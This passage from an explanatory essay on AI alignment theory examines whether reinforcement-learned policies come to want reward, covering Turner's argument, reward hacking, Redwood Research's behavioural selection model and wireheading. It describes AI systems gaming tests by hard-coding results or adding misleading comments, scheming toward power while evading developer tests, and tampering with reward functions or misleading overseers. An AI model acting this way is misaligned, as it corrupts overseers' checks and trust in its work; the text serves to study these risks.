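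This is evidence of something like belief. To be a desire, a representation must also play the right role in producing behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, list three conditions. The state must have a content that can be true or false, it must have effects, and ordinary generalisations about desire must be largely true of it. The main generalisation is that the system is disposed to act in ways that would bring about the content if the system's beliefs were true. This is very close to the action-based definition, so representationalists can't ignore behaviour, but they also require that a particular state be responsible for it.

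Chalmers explains why finding a concept in a system isn't enough to show what the system wants. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we identify the complete proposition, it could be the content of a goal, a belief or a supposition.

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in an assistant that predicts whether its grader would approve of a draft. This would show that the assistant has the information it needs to pursue approval. It wouldn't show that approval is its goal, because an assistant that only wants to help could have the same pattern. That assistant might use the pattern to answer questions about how developers train assistants, or treat the grader's opinion as evidence of what helps.

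The pattern might not even represent approval. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe for truth may instead detect what experts widely believe, if the two coincide in its training examples. A probe for approval could similarly be detecting sound advice. Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can distinguish believing something from accepting it for a practical purpose, and conclude that we need to observe behaviour in many contexts as well.

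Changing the pattern would be a stronger test. If we make the assistant represent the grader as preferring a different reply, and it then writes that reply, the pattern influences its choices. But an assistant that wants to help and trusts the grader's judgment about what helps would do the same, so we also have to change what it believes about the grader's reliability. If it is convinced that the grader is wrong about which repair works and still writes the reply the grader prefers, that is evidence that it wants approval, though it may want it only as a means to something else.

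On this view, if the assistant has no representation of a grader, it can hardly want the grader's approval. But a failed probe doesn't establish that the representation is missing. On one size of grid, Arghal and colleagues found that a simple linear probe identified 39.1% of squares correctly, while a slightly more complex probe identified 75.7% from the same kind of activity. Information that a probe can read may also be hard to change. When the researchers altered the model's activity one layer at a time, its moves stayed the same, and only changing all the layers together had an effect.

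Goldstein and Levinstein still think the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because we have complete access to a model's internal states. This seems too optimistic, since we can have access to a state without knowing what it represents. But internal evidence can help where behaviour is least informative. If an assistant selects its replies by comparing predictions of whether the printer will work, and never uses its prediction of what the user will think, that is strong evidence against the claim that it wants approval.

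### Two policies with different histories

Suppose developers train two assistants, H and A, to give printer advice. H earns reward if the printer still works a week later. A earns reward if a hired rater likes the advice before anyone has tried it. By an unlikely coincidence, the two end up behaving alike in every possible situation. They might have the same weights or produce the same behaviour in different ways.

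| What fixes the content | Same weights | Different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Functions acquired in training | Different desires | Different desires |
| What the system does and would do | Same desires | Same desires |
| Internal states, with content from their present use | Same desires | Possibly different desires |
| Internal states, with content from what they tracked in training | Possibly different desires | Possibly different desires |

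On a teleosemantic view, H may want users' printers to work, while A may want only to give sound advice. On an action-based view, H and A want the same thing, whatever that is. Representationalists need a theory of what internal states represent, and they disagree about which one is right. Chalmers distinguishes principles based on use (what a state leads the system to do) from principles based on information (what the state correlates with). The relevant correlations may be those that held in training, in which case what a state represents depends on the system's history.

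If H and A have the same weights, saying that they want different things seems to add nothing. They will give the same advice, respond to bad news in the same way, and change in the same way if developers train them further with the same rewards. A defender of the historical view could reply that the difference matters when the advice is sound but the user carries it out badly, because then A gets what it wants and H doesn't. But if both assistants drop everything else and try again when they hear that the printer is still broken, A seems just as dissatisfied as H, even though no one ever rewarded it for a working printer.

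In practice, nobody can check that two policies would behave alike in every situation, so their training histories remain useful evidence. If developers know that A's raters never saw whether a printer worked, they have good reason to test A on cases where a repair would sound right to a rater but A has reason to think it will fail.

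## The claim that reward is not what trained policies pursue

The printer assistants H and A might want working printers, sound advice, a user's approval or the reward itself. In a widely discussed essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not always push systems towards wanting reward, even though its purpose is to find policies that earn a lot of it.

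Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and, when it must choose between getting reward without completing its task and completing the task without reward, reliably chooses the reward. Suppose the taste of pizza triggers a reward signal in your brain. If you are a reward optimizer, you would choose the signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could satisfy it without representing reward.

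Turner complicates the pizza example in a footnote, guessing that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over a pizza that gave them no pleasure. But pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal. Turner also allows that trained agents may have some secondary interest in reward, and claims only that they won't primarily value it.

### What a policy-gradient update does

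The argument starts from the way training changes a network. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, is the basis of PPO, which developers later used to train many language models. The policy acts, a reward arrives, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights $\theta$ in proportion to an estimate of

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R(\tau)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward in an episode $\tau$. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make the chosen action more likely. The algorithm multiplies this by the reward, so a large reward produces a large change and a reward of zero produces none. (This leaves out the comparison with expected reward that most real systems make.)

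An invented robot either puts a piece of trash in the bin or wanders off. It bins the trash with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its only weight and $p$ starts at 20%. If it bins the trash and earns a reward of 1, an update with a step size of 1 adds $1-p=0.8$ to $\theta$, which raises $p$ to about 36%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 55%. The reward determines the size of the update but isn't stored, so the finished policy contains $\theta$ and nothing that represents reward.

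In a large network, the update changes the weights that helped to produce the action, so it tends to strengthen computations that were already at work. If the robot binned the trash because one part of its network recognised trash and another part steered towards it, both parts are likely to become more influential. Turner first wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, but withdrew this in November 2022 as untrue in general. His corrected claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain situations. Updates can also build something new, since otherwise a network with random weights could never learn anything, but Turner expects them to build mostly on what is already there. For example, an animal that runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may easily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

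### From the update to the claim

The rest of the argument has five steps:

1. An update makes the actions that preceded reward more likely in similar situations, largely by strengthening the computations that produced them.
2. Early in training, those computations are about the task and not about reward.
3. If a policy never acts on the reward signal directly, no update reinforces it for doing so.
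4. By the time a policy understands the signal well enough to act on it, it already wants other things, and acting on the signal would put those wants at risk.
5. So trained policies will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

Turner illustrates the second step with a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash away. At those moments its network is presumably processing information about the trash and the bin, so the resulting updates strengthen its ways of finding and moving trash. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" has pleasant associations. The robot may later learn that the button causes updates, but it has no obvious reason to want a device that changes its network.

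In the pizza case, the reward strengthens the thoughts you had on the way to the restaurant, such as that it will be fun to see your friends or that the shop is nearby. If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would strengthen that thought, and you would become a little more like a reward optimizer. The second step is therefore an empirical assumption about what goes on in the policy when the reward arrives.

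The third step is that a reward, however large, affects training only if the agent's exploration leads to it. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the button itself in any episode. In a million episodes, the chance that it ever does so is about one in a thousand. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent tries every possible action. Real agents don't, and one that did would soon destroy itself. Turner points out that if such a guarantee held for people, they would have to travel across the world to take the most rewarding drug.

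This step is correct about direct reinforcement, but it leaves two gaps. Networks generalise, so rewarding some actions can make a policy more likely to take another action it has never tried. A robot that earned reward for many small ways of fooling its trainer might press the button the first time it got the chance. Critics of the essay also point out that reward rarely matches the task perfectly in ordinary training, so a policy can earn extra reward by anticipating a rater's mistakes, even if it never discovers a button.

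For the fourth step, Turner describes an agent that has learned to want raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it want blueberries and so collect fewer raspberries, it may stay out of the maze, and training then never changes what it wants. But an agent that plans by predicting reward would eat the blueberry. An agent that wants raspberries might eat it too, if it expected training to change agents that earned little reward. This step therefore requires a policy that understands how training will change it, wants to prevent that, and can do so by avoiding certain experiences. Simple policies lack this understanding, and a policy sophisticated enough to have it might find that earning reward protects its wants better than avoiding reward.

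### Two theses and their scope

Turner's 2022 essay argues for the conclusion above, that trained policies will not primarily value reward, and also that reward does not measure how good outcomes are. Turner thinks it is usually more accurate to see rewards as a schedule for building habits, though many practitioners take a reward of 1 for a tidy room to mean that a tidy room has a value of 1. For example, designers often give small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. A designer can give the trash robot 0.1 for picking up a can and 1 for binning it without thinking that a can in the robot's hand is a tenth as good as a can in the bin.

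This second thesis seems right about what the number does, though a designer can also use the number to express a preference. A person who gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss probably prefers wins. Turner originally went further, concluding that reward "is therefore not an optimization target at all", but later softened this to say that reward does not automatically describe what the trained system values.

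Neither thesis implies the other. Even if rewards are only a way of building habits, one of those habits could be pursuing reward. A reward function could also perfectly express what its designer values while the trained policy, like the CoinRun agent, pursues something else.

Turner has narrowed the scope of the claim. In 2022, Turner had mainly analysed model-free methods, which don't plan ahead using a model of the environment, but thought the main lessons applied more widely. In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE. That scope still includes much of the training of language models. However, Turner also acknowledged in the 2022 essay that starting from a pretrained language model changes which computations reward can strengthen, an effect Turner had not yet analysed.

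Turner accepts that some possible agents pursue reward. One is AIXI, a mathematical ideal defined as choosing whichever actions it predicts will bring the most reward. Turner considers AIXI irrelevant in practice because there is no sign that real training produces systems that become more like it as they improve.

### Systems that plan

The writer Gwern objects that a system like AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, plainly does pursue reward. AlphaZero chooses its moves by simulating possible continuations, using a neural network to estimate its chances of winning from unfinished positions and scoring finished games by who won. The network's estimates may be wrong, but those errors matter less the more the program searches. Programs of this type give up pieces or territory when that makes victory more secure, because their reward depends on whether they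 win, not on the margin.

Turner replies that the search relies mostly on the network's estimates rather than on the reward itself, so the whole system may pursue something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. If the system chose its moves mainly by searching over the reward directly, Turner would agree with Gwern. Gwern answers that the network only stores the results of search to save time, and that storing a function's results doesn't change which function the system computes.

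Part of this dispute is about what counts as reward. If someone introduced a bug in AlphaZero's scoring code that counted certain lost positions as wins, the program would steer towards such a position whenever its search reached one, choosing reward without winning the game. It would then be behaving like a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. But because its simulations contain only the board, it would pursue whatever the reward function scores highly and never try to rewrite the scoring code or pursue the stored number itself.

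A simpler case is a program that has a language model write sixteen replies and sends the user the one a reward model scores highest. The program as a whole selects for reward, even if the language model inside it does not pursue reward. Neither this program nor AlphaZero contradicts the narrower claim of 2023, because people built the search into both systems.

Gwern has another example that does fall within the narrower claim. A network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and the left one pays more. If the network receives no input, policy-gradient training teaches it to pull the left lever. It keeps pulling left even if the experimenter swaps the levers after training. A network that has a memory, sees its past rewards, and has trained on many games in which the levers swapped will instead switch levers after a few failures, although its weights no longer change.

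Suppose that the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that there is a 1% chance that the levers have just swapped. Each failure is four times as likely if they have, so successive failures raise the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 4:99, 16:99, 64:99 and then 256:99. A network that makes the best use of this evidence will switch after four failures in a row. Training strengthens this strategy because it earns more reward than sticking with one lever.

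So a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that adjusts its behaviour to get reward, which is a good objection to any general claim that such algorithms produce only fixed habits. But this does not show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the game has no task apart from the reward. To test this, we would have to give the network a separate task and see what it did when the task and the reward conflicted. Showing a policy its past reward is also not enough to make it track reward. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent had that input and still followed the wrong partner, perhaps because following a partner had always been rewarded in training.

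### Whose target?

Another objection is that "the optimization target" could mean the target of the training algorithm or the target of the policy it produces. Nobody disputes that the algorithm's target is to maximise reward. Turner's title can seem to deny this, but the essay says explicitly that it is about the trained agent. Turner would add that "maximise" overstates what the algorithm does, since it makes small improvements based on situations the policy has met and may never get near the maximum.

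Some critics argue that experts never held the view Turner attacks. *Reward is not the optimization target* includes an appendix of quotations from the field, one of them from a survey that describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximises some long-run measure of reinforcement. Critics reply that this description is correct, because "agent" here refers to the learner and not to the finished policy. Another quotation, about animals that learn to maximise reward, may use "reward" for things like cheese and water, which animals want anyway. One critic compares Turner to someone who learns that people don't pursue genetic fitness and concludes that biologists are wrong to say that evolution favours it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) had also made the distinction between training for a goal and producing a system that pursues it familiar in AI safety.

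Turner replies partly from personal experience, having completed a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning while still believing that trained agents pursue reward. Turner also describes a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, seemed to say that trained policies maximise reward by default. A commenter suggested that Bengio meant only that training searches for such policies. Turner disagreed, but noted that Bengio later appeared to back down from the stronger claim. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, admits making the same mistake. So some people did hold the view, though textbook quotations are poor evidence of how many, and the number doesn't affect whether the view is true.

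### Policies that already know about reward

The most damaging objection is to the second step of the argument. A capable policy will understand a lot about machine learning, including its own training, so it will have a concept of reward. Turner needs a reason why it would not start to act on that concept.

In 2022 Turner considered whether an agent might begin training with the thought that putting trash away will lead to reward. He asked why we shouldn't equally suppose that an agent working in a blue room starts with the thought that putting trash away will make the wall blue. This is a fair reply for a network with random weights, which has no concept of reward or blue walls. But a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning, reward and agents that pursue reward before it earns any reward itself. If it sometimes reasons about what will score well, and a high score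 follows, the update can strengthen that reasoning, as in the version of the pizza case where you were thinking about reward.

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner withdraws the argument that systems early in training could not know about reward, and explains having written the original essay with robots in mind more than language models. Turner also now thinks it more likely that a system will pursue reward directly. Besides knowing the concept of reward, a language model may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always chase it, and may act out that stereotype because it sees itself as a smart AI.

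Once a policy has some tendency to think about reward, the diversity of its training tasks may determine whether that tendency comes to dominate. The 2022 essay raised this possibility. Training on mazes reinforces skill at mazes, and training on sonnets reinforces skill at sonnets, but both could reinforce thinking about reward because it could help with either task. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training, as long as the tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be.

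This supports the objection, but it doesn't single out reward. Following instructions is also useful for both mazes and sonnets. Turner noted in 2022 that rewarding many activities also selects for agents that simply do those activities. Diverse training favours general motives over narrow ones, but it would favour wanting reward over wanting to follow instructions only if the two motives earned different amounts of reward on some tasks.

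### Reward hacking and two meanings of "reward"

By 2025, language models often cheated on coding tasks, for example by writing the expected test results directly into a program that did not work. People asked Turner whether this "reward hacking" showed that reward was the target after all. Turner's 2025 essay answers that it does not, because the term has covered two kinds of behaviour since Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016:

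- In *reward optimization*, a system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake. It might overwrite its reward function so that it always returns the largest possible value, or search for the input to which its reward model gives the highest score.
- In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing in the test results.

According to Turner, almost everything researchers have observed is specification gaming, while the 2022 claim was about reward optimization. The best evidence Turner could cite about reward optimization was an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which led a Claude model through increasingly serious kinds of gaming to see whether it would eventually alter its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is some evidence that gaming doesn't easily generalise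 to tampering with the reward function. It is weaker evidence about what the model wanted, since a model might want reward and still not tamper because it expected to fail, or because earlier training had taught it not to interfere with that kind of code.

Turner concedes that there was no experimental evidence about systems that pursue reward without tampering. Even a model's written reasoning doesn't settle what it wants. If it writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may mean only that it wants to do well, or it may be imitating what it has read about AIs. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Turner argued against only the last of these.

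The line between the two kinds of behaviour is not always clear. In the discussion of Turner's 2025 essay, one commenter describes a model that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead altered the timer so that it always read zero. This looks like tampering with the reward, but another commenter replies that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not part of the function itself. On this view, we should ask where in the causal chain leading to the reward a system intervenes, and where in that chain its goal lies.

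*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) separates cases in which training reinforces unwanted behaviour that scores well from cases in which a model cheats on a task it has been given. A model that writes test results into a user's program after its training has ended is cheating on a task, although it has no reward to collect. Unlike Turner's distinction, this one can often be applied without knowing the model's motives.

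A weakness in Turner's defence is that it seems to use a stricter definition of reward optimization than the original. The original definition concerned only choices, so a model that reliably preferred passing the tests to writing a working program would satisfy it. The 2025 essay requires a system to pursue the reward signal for its own sake. Turner's test for a future counterexample is stricter still. The system must make the reward-only choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without having been told or explicitly taught to, and must also try to influence the signal itself.

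Ordinary cheating rarely meets even the 2022 definition. A model that hard-codes the expected test results usually can't find a working solution, so it isn't giving one up. It may also interpret the task as passing the tests. But a model that knew how to write a working program and regularly cheated because cheating scored better would be a reward optimizer in the original sense, even if it never touched the reward function. Järviniemi, who still accepts the essay's basic point, counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating as a real example of reward-seeking, while Turner counts its behaviour as specification gaming.

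Turner's commenters also disagree about whether the difference matters in practice. Some see little reason to care whether a model wants the literal reward signal, since a deployed model usually has no signal to seize. Others reply that if a model did want it, securing the reward function would become much more important, and that models that keep learning in deployment may have a signal to seize.

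Later evidence bears mainly on the prediction that trained policies won't come to value reward primarily. Finding a model that wanted only reward would not refute the claim that what policies value is a factual question, which the definition of reinforcement learning can't answer, or the claim that reward does not measure how good outcomes are. The prediction relied partly on the assumption that policies know nothing about reward when training begins, which no longer holds. Højmark and colleagues have since found that OpenAI's o3 model sided more often with what it believed its grader wanted as reinforcement learning went on, though it may have done so only as a means to something else.

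## The case that training favours seeking reward or selection

Turner's argument is mostly about the start of training, when a policy may know nothing about reward. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered which motives would still be influential at the end of training. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, they argue that training favours a motive if the behaviour it produces causes training to reinforce that motive. Wanting reward meets this condition, but so do some very different motives.

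### How training selects a motive

In this model, selection acts on cognitive patterns, which are computations in the system that affect its actions. One example is the computation that steers Turner's robot towards trash. A pattern is influential if, in many situations, the system would act very differently without it. Training selects a pattern if the training makes that pattern more influential. A motive is a pattern that favours whichever actions the system believes will lead to a certain result.

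Two factors determine which patterns end up influential. One is fitness, which is how much a pattern's behaviour contributes to the pattern's own selection. The other is everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely, such as habits from pretraining or how easily a network can represent the pattern. Mallen and Shlegeris loosely compare this to Bayesian inference, in which evidence revises a starting probability. If one motive starts out 100 times less likely than another, and training improves its relative odds by a factor of 20, the first motive is still five times less likely even though it is fitter.

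They work out fitness from the graph mentioned earlier, which describes a coding agent graded by tests and a reward model. The agent's actions determine its code. The code passes or fails each test, some of which may be wrong, and the reward model scores it. These results determine the reward for the episode. The algorithm then strengthens the patterns that led to high reward, which gives them more influence once the developers deploy the agent. That influence can have further effects, such as long-term power and whatever the agent might use it for, like making paperclips.

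With this graph, one can often judge a motive's fitness without predicting everything it would lead an agent to do. An agent that competently pursues paperclips will try to keep its influence because it needs influence to make them, so this motive is fit even though no grader has rewarded making paperclips. A motive can also be fit if what the agent wants shares a cause with selection. If good code leads both to reward and to praise from the developers, an agent that wants praise will write good code, and training will reinforce that motive. But if the agent finds a way to get praise without writing good code, wanting praise no longer helps it get selected.

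### Three kinds of fit motive

Three kinds of motive do as well as possible in this graph:

- A fitness-seeker wants, for its own sake, influence in deployment or something that closely causes it. Reward-seekers are the best-known example. Another example is the influence-seeker, which wants to go on shaping the system's behaviour and will give up reward to do so.
- A schemer, like the paperclip system described earlier, pursues selection only as a means to some further effect.
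- A kludge is a patchwork of motives for things further back in the graph, such as passing tests or pleasing the reward model. No single one of them would earn the maximum reward, but the right mixture does. Some may be active only in certain contexts, and some may be little more than rules, such as closing every bracket.

All three can behave identically in training, but they would probably behave differently in deployment:

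| Motive | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Acts as though a grader might still be scoring it |
| Influence-seeker | Behaves well enough for the developers to keep it |
| Schemer | Tries to gain lasting power when it thinks it can |
| Kludge | Behaves much as in training in familiar situations, and unpredictably in others |

The schemer's interest in power makes it somewhat less fit than the table suggests, because it may mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught, or risk being removed from deployment by trying to copy itself elsewhere.

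A reward-seeker's behaviour after training is the least clear, because there may no longer be any reward to get. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes two possibilities. An agent that thinks there is a 2% chance it is still in training might ignore the other 98% and do whatever would score best in training. Alternatively, it might give its desire for reward only a small weight and act mostly on its other motives. The second kind of agent would lose reward whenever it was in training but believed it had left, so training puts some pressure on agents to ignore the 98%. But this pressure is weak if agents in training are rarely that confident that they have left.

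"Reward" can also mean more than one thing here. In basic policy-gradient training, the algorithm strengthens the action at step $t$ in proportion to its return,

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

A system could therefore want a high return for its current action or a high reward for the whole episode. Suppose developers grade a plan and the code based on it separately, and use each grade to reinforce only its own step. A system that wants reward for the episode would give up one point on the plan to gain three on the code, while a system that cares only about its current action would not. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, in which case the two motives lead to the same behaviour. So even if we knew that such a model wanted reward, we could not tell from its training record which reward it wanted.

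### When a wrong test pays

The developers presumably wanted the agent to write code that does what the user asked. But if the graders make mistakes, an agent with that motive gets less reward than it could.

Suppose that the agent has to write a function that gives the number of days in February of any year. There are five tests, and one of them wrongly expects 29 days for 2023, which was not a leap year. The agent earns a point for each test its code passes, plus a reward model's score between 0 and 1. (The numbers are invented.)

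| Program | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Correct except for 2023 | 5 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Correct except for 2023, with a comment that makes the exception look like a requirement | 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that wants to give the user a working program writes the correct one and earns a reward of 4.9. An agent that only wants to pass the tests has no reason to add the misleading comment, so it may earn just 5.6. A reward-seeker adds the comment and earns 5.9, as do a schemer trying to get selected and a kludge that wants both to pass tests and to please the reward model.

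If the agent tries each program equally often, its average reward is about 5.5. An algorithm that compares each reward with this average will make the correct program less likely and the other two more likely. On this task, then, training works against the motive the developers intended.

How much this matters depends on how common such tasks are. Suppose one task in 20 has a wrong test like this, and correct programs earn 5.9 on the others. An agent that always writes correct programs then averages 5.85, only 0.05 less than a reward-seeker. If training can stop within 0.05 of the best average, it can still produce this agent, just as it can produce an agent with a proxy goal when pursuing the proxy loses little reward. Training could also produce an agent that mostly wants to write correct code but has a minor habit of making exceptions for wrong tests.

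Developers can make training more likely to select the intended motive by correcting faulty tests. They can also use inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions so that exploiting a faulty test counts as following them.

### Reasons to expect reward-seeking

AI 2027 gives a simple argument for reward-seeking. If a system wants anything else, it will sometimes earn less reward than it would have by trying to get reinforced, and training will then push it towards doing that. But this argument supports a schemer or a good enough kludge equally well, since both can also earn the maximum reward. To favour reward-seeking over these, we need considerations other than reward.

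Training may favour reward-seeking because thinking about reward can help with tasks that have little else in common. An agent that has learned habits for coding and mathematics has none for spreadsheets, but it may be able to work out what the grader will reward. If it then scores well, training strengthens its tendency to think about reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns from text instead of memorising each passage. The argument is weaker if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, because the agent could then earn the maximum reward with a specialised motive for each.

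Another argument is simplicity. A network may need fewer parameters to represent one motive that works everywhere than to represent a long list of specialised ones. This favours reward-seekers and schemers over kludges, but not reward-seekers over schemers.

Reward-seekers may have a speed advantage over schemers because they don't have to work out that earning reward will eventually serve a further goal, such as making more paperclips. Redwood Research adds that a schemer needs some way to stop pursuing reward when doing so no longer serves its goal. If the schemer never has to stop during training, the part of the network responsible for stopping may weaken from disuse. The system would then want reward for its own sake, though it had originally wanted it only as a means.

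On the other hand, there are far more possible distant goals than ways of wanting reward, and almost any of them could make a system a schemer. One commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objects that we can't conclude anything from counting goals unless we also know how likely a network is to learn each one. This seems right, because a million goals that networks almost never learn could together be less likely than one they learn easily.

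These arguments don't favour reward over other goals close to selection. Influence in deployment is also a simple goal that applies to every task, so if these arguments make reward-seeking plausible, they make influence-seeking plausible too.

### Reasons to doubt it

Speed also counts against reward-seeking, because habits are faster than reasoning about a grader. An agent that automatically runs the tests after every change doesn't have to consider whether doing so will raise its score. A reward-seeker could have the same habits, but it would also have to recognise when to override them. If overriding them rarely mattered in training, the habits alone would do almost as well.

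Pretraining also has a strong influence. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, so they still behave much as they did after pretraining. Turner's point about exploration applies to motives as well as actions. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) notes that a reward function never evaluates motives the system doesn't try out. Early accidents can therefore have lasting effects. If an agent tries a clumsy cheat and a grader penalises it, the agent may never discover a subtler version that would have worked.

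Developers also test their systems before deploying them, so reward isn't the only thing that determines which motives survive. If a reward-seeker fails the test described earlier, in which developers credibly offer high reward for harmful behaviour, the developers may retrain it or not deploy it. Once developers reject systems for reasons other than reward, an effect can matter to selection as a whole without affecting reward, contrary to the assumption behind the screening-off argument.

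Testing does not necessarily favour the motive the developers intended. Influence-seekers and schemers want to reach deployment, so they have a reason to turn down the offer. Redwood Research worries that developers who keep retraining until the warning signs disappear could replace an obvious reward-seeker with an influence-seeker or schemer, or with a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers.

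AI 2027 adds that most people aren't obsessed with their own reinforcement, even though reward has shaped their habits all their lives. The closest exceptions may be drug addicts and people who deliberately put their own happiness above everything else. This is some evidence that reward learning doesn't generally produce reward-seekers, though people, unlike these AI systems, don't learn to behave by doing thousands of graded tasks.

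Weighing these considerations is a matter of judgement. In April 2025, three of AI 2027's forecasters estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in an advanced system they imagined for 2027. They gave reinforcement 50%, 5% and 20%. They gave proxies, including generally useful things like power and knowledge, 50%, 80% and 50%. A system could have several goals, so these numbers need not add up to 100%. A year later, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argued that the misbehaviour of current systems was still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembled fitness-seeking.

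### What selection leaves out

A follow-up essay of May 2026 still describes the behavioural selection model as quite predictive, especially in the short to medium term, but acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which might turn out to be the main cause of AI systems' motives. Oliver Habryka had raised this objection in response to the original. The follow-up compares AI systems with people, who get many of their motives from culture rather than from the selection of their ancestors' behaviour.

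Reflection could be especially disruptive for a reward-seeker. Redwood Research imagines one that gets strong evidence that nobody is rewarding it any more. It might act as though it were still in training or fall back on other motives, but it might also start to think about what to pursue instead, with unpredictable results. If so, we could know what training selected and still not know what the system will want after months of work.

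### Motives and desires

Mallen and Shlegeris attribute motives only to predict behaviour, as with the X-seekers described earlier, and make no claim about inner states. Their definition covers any behaviour, because we can always describe a system as seeking to perform exactly the actions it performs. They consider this an advantage, since it lets them treat goals and habits alike. But it also means a system can be an "X-seeker" without wanting X in any ordinary sense. For example, an agent that closes every bracket counts as seeking closed brackets, though most of us would call this a habit.

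This definition is in some tension with the rest of the model. Training strengthens computations inside a network, so a motive can gain influence only if some computation produces the behaviour we describe. If an agent's apparent wish for reward is the combined effect of 50 separate habits, training will strengthen or weaken those habits, possibly at different rates. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" more specifically, to mean internal features that lie between a model's input and its choice of words, but it also doesn't claim that models feel desires.

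Even if these motives count as desires, theories of content differ on what they are desires for. Suppose training produces a schemer that would give up reward, influence and everything else for more paperclips. On an action-based view, it wants paperclips. On a teleosemantic view, a desire is for the effect that explains why selection preserved it. Paperclips can't be that effect, because the system would make them only after its selection. If we consider only its reinforcement learning, we would have to say that the system wants something earlier in the graph, such as reward. A defender of teleosemantics could avoid this odd conclusion by arguing that the system built its desire from concepts it acquired in pretraining.

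### Satisfying a wish for high scores

If a system wants high scores, its developers could give it high scores. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends this for unintended wants that take little to satisfy. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger gives them no reason to steal when food is easy to get. Similarly, an agent has less reason to cheat if it is sure to get a top score unless it is caught undermining its developers.

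To find out how much payment is enough, developers would offer the system a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, then adjust the payment until the system was indifferent. When Redwood Research tried a rough version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences. This is only weak evidence that it has none, because it may have learned that it isn't supposed to have any.

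The proposal has other problems. A satisfied system might put less effort into its work. If it also has a more ambitious goal, such as gaining power, satisfying its wish for high scores could leave that goal in control. And a guaranteed score would not stop a system that cheats out of habit. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) therefore suggests giving systems a wish to score well before they start to cheat. Such a system would be like a student who wants to do work that deserves a good grade and stays proud of it even if the teacher records the wrong mark.

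*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) describes a first test with Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained it on documents about an AI with a mild wish for a score of 1, and then on examples of that AI reasoning its way into cheating. They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems that each had one wrong test, so correct programs earned nothing. When they later told the model it would score 1 whatever it did, it cheated on about 10% of new problems. A version trained without the reasoning examples cheated on nearly all of them.

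It is doubtful that the model had come to want a high score. When told that its score was not guaranteed, it also cheated on easy problems whose tests were all correct, where an honest solution would have earned full marks. It may only have learned to cheat whenever a prompt included this warning.

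## Wireheading: wanting the signal itself

A system wireheads when it acts on its reward signal, or on the mechanism that produces it, instead of on the intended outcome. This seems like better evidence that the system wants the signal than cheating whenever its prompt mentions a score, since a model may do that without wanting the score.

Suppose a robot waters a bed of tomatoes. A sensor in the soil sends readings to a program, which turns them into rewards, and the gardener adjusts the program from time to time. The robot could wirehead in three ways:

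- It could rewrite the program so that it always returns the highest reward.
- It could put the sensor in a cup of water.
- It could mislead the gardener into adjusting the program in its favour.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls the first and third reward function tampering, because both change how the program turns readings into rewards. The cup of water is input tampering, because it leaves the program unchanged but gives it wrong information. If the robot floods the bed until the plants rot, it isn't tampering, because the soil really is wet and the fault lies in the reward function the gardener chose.

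### Rats that worked for a current

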